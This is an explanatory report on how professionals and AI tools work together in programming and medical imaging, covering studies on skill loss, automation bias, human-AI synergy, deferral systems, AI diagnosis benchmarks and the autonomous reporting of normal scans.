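People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers who regularly used Python two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half the programmers, chosen at random, could consult a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

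The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors, the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them on their own.

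Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or fix their code, and they fell into three groups with average scores between 24% and 39%. Twelve others asked it to explain concepts or code, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%, about as well as the people without AI or better. But the programmers weren't randomly assigned to these ways of using it, and more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions.

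The trial measured how much people learned about one library in about half an hour, so it does not show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Participants were also told to work as fast as possible, which encourages delegation. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because their users have to think less about what to ask.

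Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs:

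| Type of question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is in recognising one's own code, which is easier for anyone who has typed it and isn't essential for a reviewer. The gap in understanding the code's purpose is more worrying. But the last type of question, arguably the closest to a reviewer's job, showed no difference. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students who use an agent still understand how their website behaves.

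When the students then had to add features without the agent, both groups did about equally well. The agent users started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The students were working for course credit on a small game, so professionals who expect to maintain their code for years might try harder to understand it.

There is less evidence about the long run. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a stronger pattern associated with AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to elite competitions. Such records can't establish that AI caused the difference. Better data are scarce because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, records of AI use cover millions of interactions but not what anyone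 learned. Most experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

### Can better review methods help?

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have professionals decide before they see the AI's answer. PRAIM's safety net worked this way, and radiologists rejected most of its alerts, so they didn't accept them automatically. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read 112 mammography examinations alone and then again with AI. They changed 9.7% of their classifications. Their sensitivity for suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, while their ability to recognise unsuspicious breasts changed little.

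The study compared the trainees' answers with expert opinion, not with confirmed cancers. All ten trainees also did their own reading before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done in the reverse order. Reading first also has an obvious drawback, because the professional does the whole job before the AI contributes anything.

Forming an independent answer is impractical in coding because it would mean writing the program. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of GitHub Copilot, suggests a less demanding approach in which programmers predict what a change should look like before the tool shows it. This might expose a mismatch between what they expected and what the AI wrote, but the study did not test it.

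A manager can also plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Suppose a reviewer catches 14% of the planted errors and also finds three real ones in a month. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 21 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 18. Without the planted errors, the manager would know only about the three that the reviewer found.

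Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether they do, because each tester saw only one. Planting errors takes reviewers' time, and an organisation has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient or a live system.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend showing the AI's uncertainty, which could direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and the confidence scores of the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A high score beside a wrong answer would make the error harder to catch. General warnings are not a reliable substitute, because they don't show which answers to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence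 Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Explanations have had mixed results. *Ivie* (2024) describes a tool that puts brief explanations beside newly generated code, and programmers who tried it understood the code better. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent also summarised its edits, but students who used it understood their code less well than students who wrote their own. Explanations may help more when people ask for them, as the high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did.

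Making people approve changes in smaller pieces might also help. Balepur and colleagues found that students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. However, the first group had only seven students and the second had six, and the first group had also scored higher on a web programming test before the experiment.

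Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors preserve their skills by practising regularly with the AI switched off. The Polish centres already had days without AI, and detection fell on those days, so time without the software may not be enough. The letter also recommends that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. This would let a hospital notice a decline before the software failed and doctors had to work without it, though it wouldn't prevent the decline.

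## Do professionals and AI do better together than either alone?

A professional who misses many of an AI's errors may still do better with the AI than without it, because the AI is usually right. But the two together may not do better than the more accurate of them alone. For example, if a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and 85% of the time with an AI, and the AI is right 90% of the time alone, the pair is more accurate than the doctor but less accurate than the AI.

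Researchers call it augmentation when a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Most studies test only for augmentation. MASAI, for example, compared radiologists with and without AI support but had no group in which the AI read alone.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, which puts measures such as accuracy and error rates on one scale.

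The pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. Compared with the better of the two working alone, they did slightly worse:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation of open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
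| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Human-AI pairs did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but the estimated effect of pairing on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero. Radiology screening is a decision task. Coding involves both, since writing a change is creation and approving it is a decision.

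Whether the person or the AI is better at the task seems to matter more. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people alone were right about fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

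Comparing pairs with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone is a little unfair to the pairs. When the two are about equally good, luck partly decides which one scores higher in an experiment, so the pair has to beat a score that luck has probably raised. An organisation also has to choose between the person and the AI before it knows which will do better. But these problems can't easily explain why pairs did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was clearly better than the person.

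### What newer studies add

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and found similar results. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

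The first figure comes from 451 experiments and the second from only 54, because most researchers still don't measure how the AI performs alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers who used them checked only small samples of their work. Still, the two analyses agree, so the lack of synergy was probably not limited to older AI.

In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas in the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, so the newer result is only a reason to test explanations further.

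*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn to work with AI. People who never find out whether their answers were right have little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The objection matters more for screening, where a radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed cancer, than for programming, where a programmer can run the code straight away.

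A professional and an AI sometimes do better together than the AI alone, even when the AI is better than the professional. *LungDiag*, a study of software that diagnoses lung diseases from health records, compared the software with nine respiratory physicians on 110 patients. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual cases found with the share of diagnoses that were right. The software scored 0.745 and the best unaided physician 0.541, but physicians using the software scored 0.834. The physicians evidently contributed knowledge that the software lacked. This is one small study, so it doesn't overturn the average.

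### Why radiologists gain less than they should

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

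The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists tended to do better with AI when it rated a disease as very likely or very unlikely, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from the same evidence. They found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

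An invented example shows how the two mistakes work. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI then reports evidence of the same strength. The radiologist's conclusion can be written as:

final odds = starting odds × own evidence × (AI's evidence)ʷ

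Here w is the weight the radiologist gives the AI. If the AI has found a separate sign of disease, w should be 1, and the odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6, or 36 to 9, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight (w = 0.5) gets only 62%. If the AI has reacted to the same shadow as the radiologist, w should be 0 and the probability stays at 40%, but a radiologist who treats the AI's finding as new evidence would get 80%.

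Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but worsen the second. To do better, they would need to know what the AI's prediction was based on, and a probability alone does not show this.

It is also hard to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI help. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited, and weaker readers did not consistently gain more than strong ones.

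This is compatible with the mammography experiment, in which experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions, because a reader who resists more of the AI's errors may also ignore more of its right answers, as some experts on Barrett's oesophagus did. A hospital that wants to know which radiologists benefit from the AI would therefore have to measure each radiologist's performance with and without it, on enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance.

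Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

### How deferral works

Under a deferral rule, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. In the simplest version, an organisation sets a confidence threshold. The AI decides the cases where its confidence is above the threshold, and a professional decides the rest without having to weigh the AI's answer.

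Take an AI that is confident on 80% of cases and gets 99% of them right. On the other 20% it gets 79% right. Its overall accuracy is:

0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 79% = 95.0%

A professional who gets 88% of the hard cases right takes them over:

0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 88% = 96.8%

Per 1,000 cases, errors fall from 50 to 32, and the professional reads only 200. The gain depends on two things:

gain = share of cases deferred × (professional's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

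In the example this is 0.20 × (88% − 79%), or 1.8 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the professional's accuracy on the easy cases, so a professional can be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result. For instance, someone who got 95% of the easy cases right would have an overall accuracy of 93.6%, which is lower than the AI's.

The gain disappears easily, however. The table assumes the same AI and a professional who is right on 95% of the easy cases:

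| Situation | Cases the professional decides, per 1,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 0 | 95.0% |
| Deferral works as planned | 200 | 96.8% |
| AI is wrongly confident on half the hard cases | 100 | 95.9% |
| AI is wrongly confident on all the hard cases | 0 | 95.0% |
| AI's confidence is unrelated to difficulty | 200 | 94.7% |
| Professional is right on 79% of hard cases | 200 | 95.0% |
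| Professional is right on 70% of hard cases | 200 | 93.2% |

In the third and fourth rows, poor calibration makes the AI keep cases that it should pass to the professional, though an organisation can often fix this by moving the threshold. In the fifth row, no threshold would help, because the professional receives a random fifth of the cases, most of them easy ones that the AI would have handled better.

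The last two rows concern the professional. Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, as the ear infection images were, so an organisation that measures its staff on ordinary cases will probably overestimate how much they would add on deferred ones. Professionals may also perform differently when they see only difficult cases all day, perhaps because they tire or because they pay more attention.

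Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested a planned division of work. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. Splitting a task into parts also differs from deferral, which divides the cases between them.

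### A deferral system for mammograms and chest X-rays

Google researchers built and tested a deferral system called CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC works with an existing imaging AI and does not process the images itself. It learns from past cases whether the AI or the clinicians have been more reliable at a given AI score, using only that score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis for each case. On a new case, the AI's score determines whether CoDoC accepts the AI's answer or passes the case to a clinician.

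CoDoC is better than a fixed threshold because it takes the clinicians' record into account. If they do no better than the AI on cases with a middling score, CoDoC need not send them those cases.

On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, while missing no more cancers. It also cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems, and with three of them it cut false alarms by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed disease.

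The researchers used decisions that clinicians had already made during ordinary work, so the test could not show how those clinicians would perform if they received only the deferred cases. The rule could also go out of date. If a new scanner shifted the AI's scores, as happened with Google's mammography system in London, CoDoC would send the wrong cases to clinicians until somebody retrained it on recent ones.

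### When the AI is much better alone

Deferral has less to offer when the AI is better than the professional on nearly every kind of case. Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, may be an example. It runs several AI agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that challenge each other's conclusions like a panel of doctors. In October 2026, *Science* published a comparison of the system with generalist physicians:

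| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The figures appear in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains how the test works. The system or physician starts with a brief summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record. When the system or physician commits to a diagnosis, another program, the judge, scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

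An earlier version of the study was criticized because the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy wrote in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that these conditions stripped away the complexity of real practice. The new version partly addresses this by also testing physicians with references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% on the hard cases without references and 36% with them. References closed less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between the unaided physicians and the AI system, which scored 83%. The physicians still worked alone, whereas a patient with a baffling illness would usually see specialists.

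Other features of the simulation could have favoured either side. When a physician or the system ordered a test that was not in the record, the gatekeeper made up a realistic result, which can't contain the clue the real test might have provided. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the published journal cases during training. That is less likely for the emergency cases, which come from hospital records with restricted access, and the system led by more than 33 points on those cases too.

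The emergency cases all came from patients admitted to a hospital. A clinic also sees many people with minor illnesses or none, and a system that is good at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for them. The benchmark counts the cost of tests, and a version of the system designed to save money scored 81% on the hard cases, so the high score doesn't seem to depend on ordering every test. But neither version had to decide that a patient needed no diagnosis.

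Despite these reservations, a gap of 47 points on hard cases is too large to dismiss. Microsoft's system is also not the only one to outperform physicians. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which o1, an older OpenAI model, did better than physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases.

### Should a physician still have the final decision?

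Suppose that a physician sees the system's diagnosis on one of the hard cases and can overrule it. The pair's accuracy would be:

83% × (1 − share of right diagnoses the physician rejects) + 17% × share of wrong diagnoses the physician corrects

A physician who rejected 5% of the AI's correct diagnoses would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and would have to correct about 24% of its wrong ones to make up for that. This would be hard for someone who solves 36% of cases of this kind alone, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for people too. Even a physician who always knew when the AI was wrong, and solved 36% of those cases, would raise accuracy only to about 89%.

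This arithmetic is the main argument against giving the physician an unrestricted veto. The meta-analyses support it, since when the AI was stronger, people with the final say tended to lose part of its advantage. Automation bias is a different objection. A physician who accepts nearly everything the AI recommends adds little accuracy, but the physician's signature suggests to the patient that somebody has checked.

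However, the simulation gave the system a clean and accurate record. In a hospital, somebody has to notice when a patient has misunderstood a question or a laboratory has mixed up two samples. A physician who examines the patient has evidence the system lacks, and evidence of that kind was what helped in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Some errors also do more harm than others, which an accuracy score does not show. A physician who corrected only a few wrong diagnoses might still be worth having if those few would have led to dangerous treatment.

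A diagnosis is also only one part of the decision. Doctors often have to begin treatment while several illnesses are still possible, so they need a good list of the alternatives, called a differential diagnosis. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that in a study by Rao and colleagues at Harvard, language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker on this list. However accurate the diagnosis, the choice of treatment still depends on which risks the patient is willing to take.

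These arguments support keeping a physician in charge of treatment more strongly than they support letting one physician discard an AI's diagnosis. When the two disagree, a hospital could order another test or ask a specialist instead of automatically accepting either diagnosis. The physician could still catch errors caused by bad information, and accuracy would suffer less when the physician was wrong. This would take extra time and tests, so a hospital would need to try it before adopting it widely.

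Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The comparison will show whether the system still outperforms physicians when the patients are real. To find out whether a physician using the system does better than the system alone, the researchers would also need a group of physicians who see its answer before they decide.

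## When can AI report a scan without a radiologist?

A few imaging products are authorised to clear patients without a specialist looking at the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first, for diabetic eye disease, in 2018. European certificates followed for chest X-rays in 2022 and for screening mammograms in September 2026. A professional still examines anyone these products flag, so the main danger is that they clear someone who is ill.

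### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can prevent blindness. The AI device IDx-DR checks photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office for this damage. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives IDx-DR's two possible results: the retinopathy is more than mild and the patient should see an eye specialist, or the patient should be screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, IDx-DR gives neither result.

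*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. The software's maker paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director of the company. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the end. To establish the true diagnosis, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images, which expert readers graded without knowing the AI's answer.

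Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. Its adjusted sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the formal test of sensitivity only had to rule out a true value of 75%. Another 40 people lacked a reference diagnosis. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

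IDx-DR therefore cleared 25 people who should have seen a specialist. Most had milder disease, since it flagged 37 of the 38 people whose sight was in danger. Patients it clears are advised to return in a year, which gives it another chance to detect the cases it missed. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye checks.

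However, a negative result covers only one disease. IDx-DR didn't flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, and it wasn't designed to. A patient could easily mistake "no diabetic retinopathy" for "healthy eyes".

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink has a wider task, because it must rule out every kind of abnormality that a chest X-ray can show. The Lithuanian company Oxipit develops it and, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*, has belonged to the imaging firm Sectra since April 2026. ChestLink writes the final report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

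Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* states that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before certification, with a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors. Each hospital starts with an audit of its past X-rays to see what share ChestLink could report. Radiologists and Oxipit's staff then check ChestLink's reports on new patients before it reports alone.

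Danish researchers independently tested ChestLink on 1,529 hospital X-rays. The lead author, Louis Plesner, told AuntMinnie that they could not find a single X-ray on which it had made a major mistake. But ChestLink correctly cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, according to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2023). It should save more work in primary care, where more patients are healthy. In a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, described by Oxipit (2022), it flagged 99.8% of abnormal X-rays and cleared 36.4% of normal ones. At that rate, it would clear about 29% of all X-rays if 80% were normal.

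Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, collected 11 studies of AI that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Four of them show how much the results depend on the patients as well as the software:

| Study | Share of X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays missed | Sensitivity | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
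|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (ChestLink) | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| Netherlands | 53.0% | 18 of 225 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| India | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 | 66.7% | 0.1% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because very few of the patients had anything wrong. ChestLink missed fewer than one in 100 abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because most of the Danish patients were ill. A hospital that compared the two only by the share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal (the last column) would therefore choose the wrong product.

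### Normal screening mammograms

Vara's certificate, announced on 2 September 2026, lets its software report mammograms without a radiologist if the software classifies them as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read all other examinations. The certificate applies only to organised screening, so the software can't clear a woman who has come to a clinic with a lump. Like ChestLink, the product is in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices in the EU. The Next Web notes that Vara has not named the body that assessed the product.

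VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), which reproduces the press release, describes supporting evidence from the German study PRAIM and from seven years of monitoring the software in use.

### Why start with normal scans?

Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so clearing even the most obvious ones would save a lot of reading. The software also doesn't have to be good at hard cases, because it can pass them to a radiologist. Diagnosing disease is harder to automate. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains that radiologists often disagree about abnormal X-rays and use the patient's history to interpret them, whereas ChestLink has only the image. Plesner made the same distinction after the comparison of four chest X-ray tools with radiologists, and told RSNA that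 AI is effective at identifying normal X-rays but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses".

Even "normal" is hard to define, though. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that studies define the word differently, and that a normal X-ray for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may look different from a young person's. The right advice can also depend on facts outside the image. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

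The two kinds of error also differ greatly in how likely they are to be corrected, because a radiologist will look at a healthy scan that the AI wrongly flags, but nobody looks at an abnormal scan that it wrongly clears. Developers therefore set a very cautious threshold for clearing a scan, and ChestLink leaves most normal X-rays to radiologists.

### What a threshold costs

The software gives each examination a risk score and clears those below a threshold. Raising the threshold clears more normal scans but also misses more cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 past examinations, in which radiologists would read only those the AI rated high-risk. Human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

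Norway's programme screens about 247,000 women a year and finds cancer in 0.63% of them, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). If the simulation held for the whole programme, each year radiologists would do about 346,000 fewer readings and miss about 42 cancers that they now find. At one minute per reading, that is one missed cancer for every 140 hours of radiologists' time saved.

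A more cautious threshold might avoid most of this loss. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* summarises a Swedish simulation by Dembrower and colleagues, in which AI could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected, and could halve the workload.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared different thresholds for one product on the same 10,889 women in Scotland. One person still read every examination. The AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal, and it also sent suspicious mammograms for an extra check. The researchers' preferred settings cut the workload by up to 31% and found 11 extra cancers. Three less sensitive combinations cut it by 33% to 36% but found only 9 or 10. A few points of extra workload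 savings therefore cost one or two cancers in a group of this size.

The closest thing to a direct test of autonomous triage is AITIC, a Spanish study of 31,301 women. The software was Transpara, the product used in MASAI. It gave each examination a score, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* states that only those above 7 would go to radiologists. Two radiologists read those with AI support. Every examination also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women:

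| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Change in radiologists' readings | – | −63.6% |

The figures Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* are encouraging, but AITIC both let AI clear some scans alone and gave radiologists AI support on the others. Clearing a scan can't find a cancer, so the extra cancers must have come from the scans radiologists read with AI support. A programme that gave them this support on every scan might have found even more.

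*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, about 6% of the number found by standard reading. For ten of the 11, only one of the two radiologists in standard reading had spotted the cancer, so these were probably subtle. ScreenPoint doesn't say how many of the 11 were cleared by the AI and how many were missed by radiologists despite its support.

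Hovda and colleagues calculate that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of the working time of Norway's breast radiologists, so a 63.6% cut in that reading would free about four full-time radiologists out of 71. But if recalls also rose by 0.7 percentage points, as in AITIC, the extra examinations would take up the time of more than one of those four. The saving would be smaller still because the scans that AI clears are the quickest to read.

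### How Vara monitors its software

Vara's ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring) is designed to address the kind of threshold problem that Google's system had in London. It sets an operating point, or threshold, for each site, then tracks several signs that the threshold may no longer suit that site.

One of these is the mammography hardware. In the Scottish study, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the machines because earlier work suggested that a change could affect the AI's results. An ordinary screening programme can't do that for years. The AI still recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, which may have been due to a software update to the machines before the study. The vendor had advised recalibrating the AI, but there was no time.

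ATMON also monitors "system health", which includes faults unrelated to the AI's judgement. A coding error in an older computer system kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the Scottish researchers' AI. Such a fault only reduces the amount of data in a study, but it could leave thousands of women waiting for a result in a programme that relied on AI.

ATMON tracks daily performance signals and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every scan. Vara compares this to an aircraft's autopilot handing control back to the pilots. The comparison holds only if the site still has enough radiologists to take over. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would have to delay results or find readers elsewhere.

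### What monitoring can't detect quickly

ATMON should detect a sudden fault or a jump in the recall rate within days, but a cancer in a scan that nobody read may not be found until the next screening round, two years later in Norway and three in the UK.

The detection rate gives an earlier but weak signal. An average Norwegian centre screens about 15,400 women and finds about 97 cancers a year, and that number would often rise or fall by 10 by chance alone. Suppose the centre used autonomous triage and missed 2.7% of these cancers, as in the Norwegian simulation. If a new scanner doubled the miss rate, the centre would find two or three fewer cancers a year, a change far too small to notice.

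Hospitals normally find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare different radiologists' reports on the same scan. Nash and colleagues point out that this isn't possible when no radiologist has reported the scan. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI has cleared. This would reveal gross failures and help radiologists and trainees stay familiar with normal scans, but it would rarely find a missed cancer. If radiologists at the Norwegian centre read 5% of its cleared mammograms, they could expect to find a missed cancer about once every seven or eight years.

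Pooling the samples from many sites and linking every cleared scan to a cancer registry would both help. Vara already runs in much of the German programme, so it could detect a problem common to many sites much sooner than one hospital could. A problem at only one site, such as a badly adjusted scanner, would still be hard to find.

### The main objection to Vara's evidence

The strongest criticism of Vara's certificate is that PRAIM did not test what the certificate allows. Eisemann and colleagues kept the German programme's usual double reading, so whenever the AI tagged a cancer as normal, two radiologists could still find it.

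PRAIM is still relevant because autonomous triage would have missed the cancers that radiologists found in scans tagged "normal". But radiologists who could see the tag may have looked less carefully, and the study had no interval cancer results to show what they had overlooked. Counting only the cancers they found would therefore probably underestimate how many autonomous triage would have missed.

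Vara doesn't address this objection directly in its announcements. In its press release, the company calls PRAIM "an important evidence base" because of the study's real-world design. Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, argues that changes in performance outside a study and the need for continuous human oversight were bigger obstacles to autonomous use than the algorithm's accuracy. Muff says ATMON was built to solve both problems, and expects the certificate to make more prospective research on autonomous systems possible.

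This is a good argument for ATMON. Monitoring can show that a site's results have changed since the software was switched on, but not that the number of missed cancers was acceptable to begin with. To show that, Vara would need to publish how many cancers its software cleared at the certified threshold, including those that later appeared as interval cancers. The assessors may have seen such figures, but screening programmes need them too.

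### Radiologists' views and the state of adoption

Researchers who have tested AI in screening are cautious about removing the radiologist. Jessie Gommers, first author on the MASAI results, told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The AITIC team thinks autonomous triage could be safe, but that programmes would first need automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

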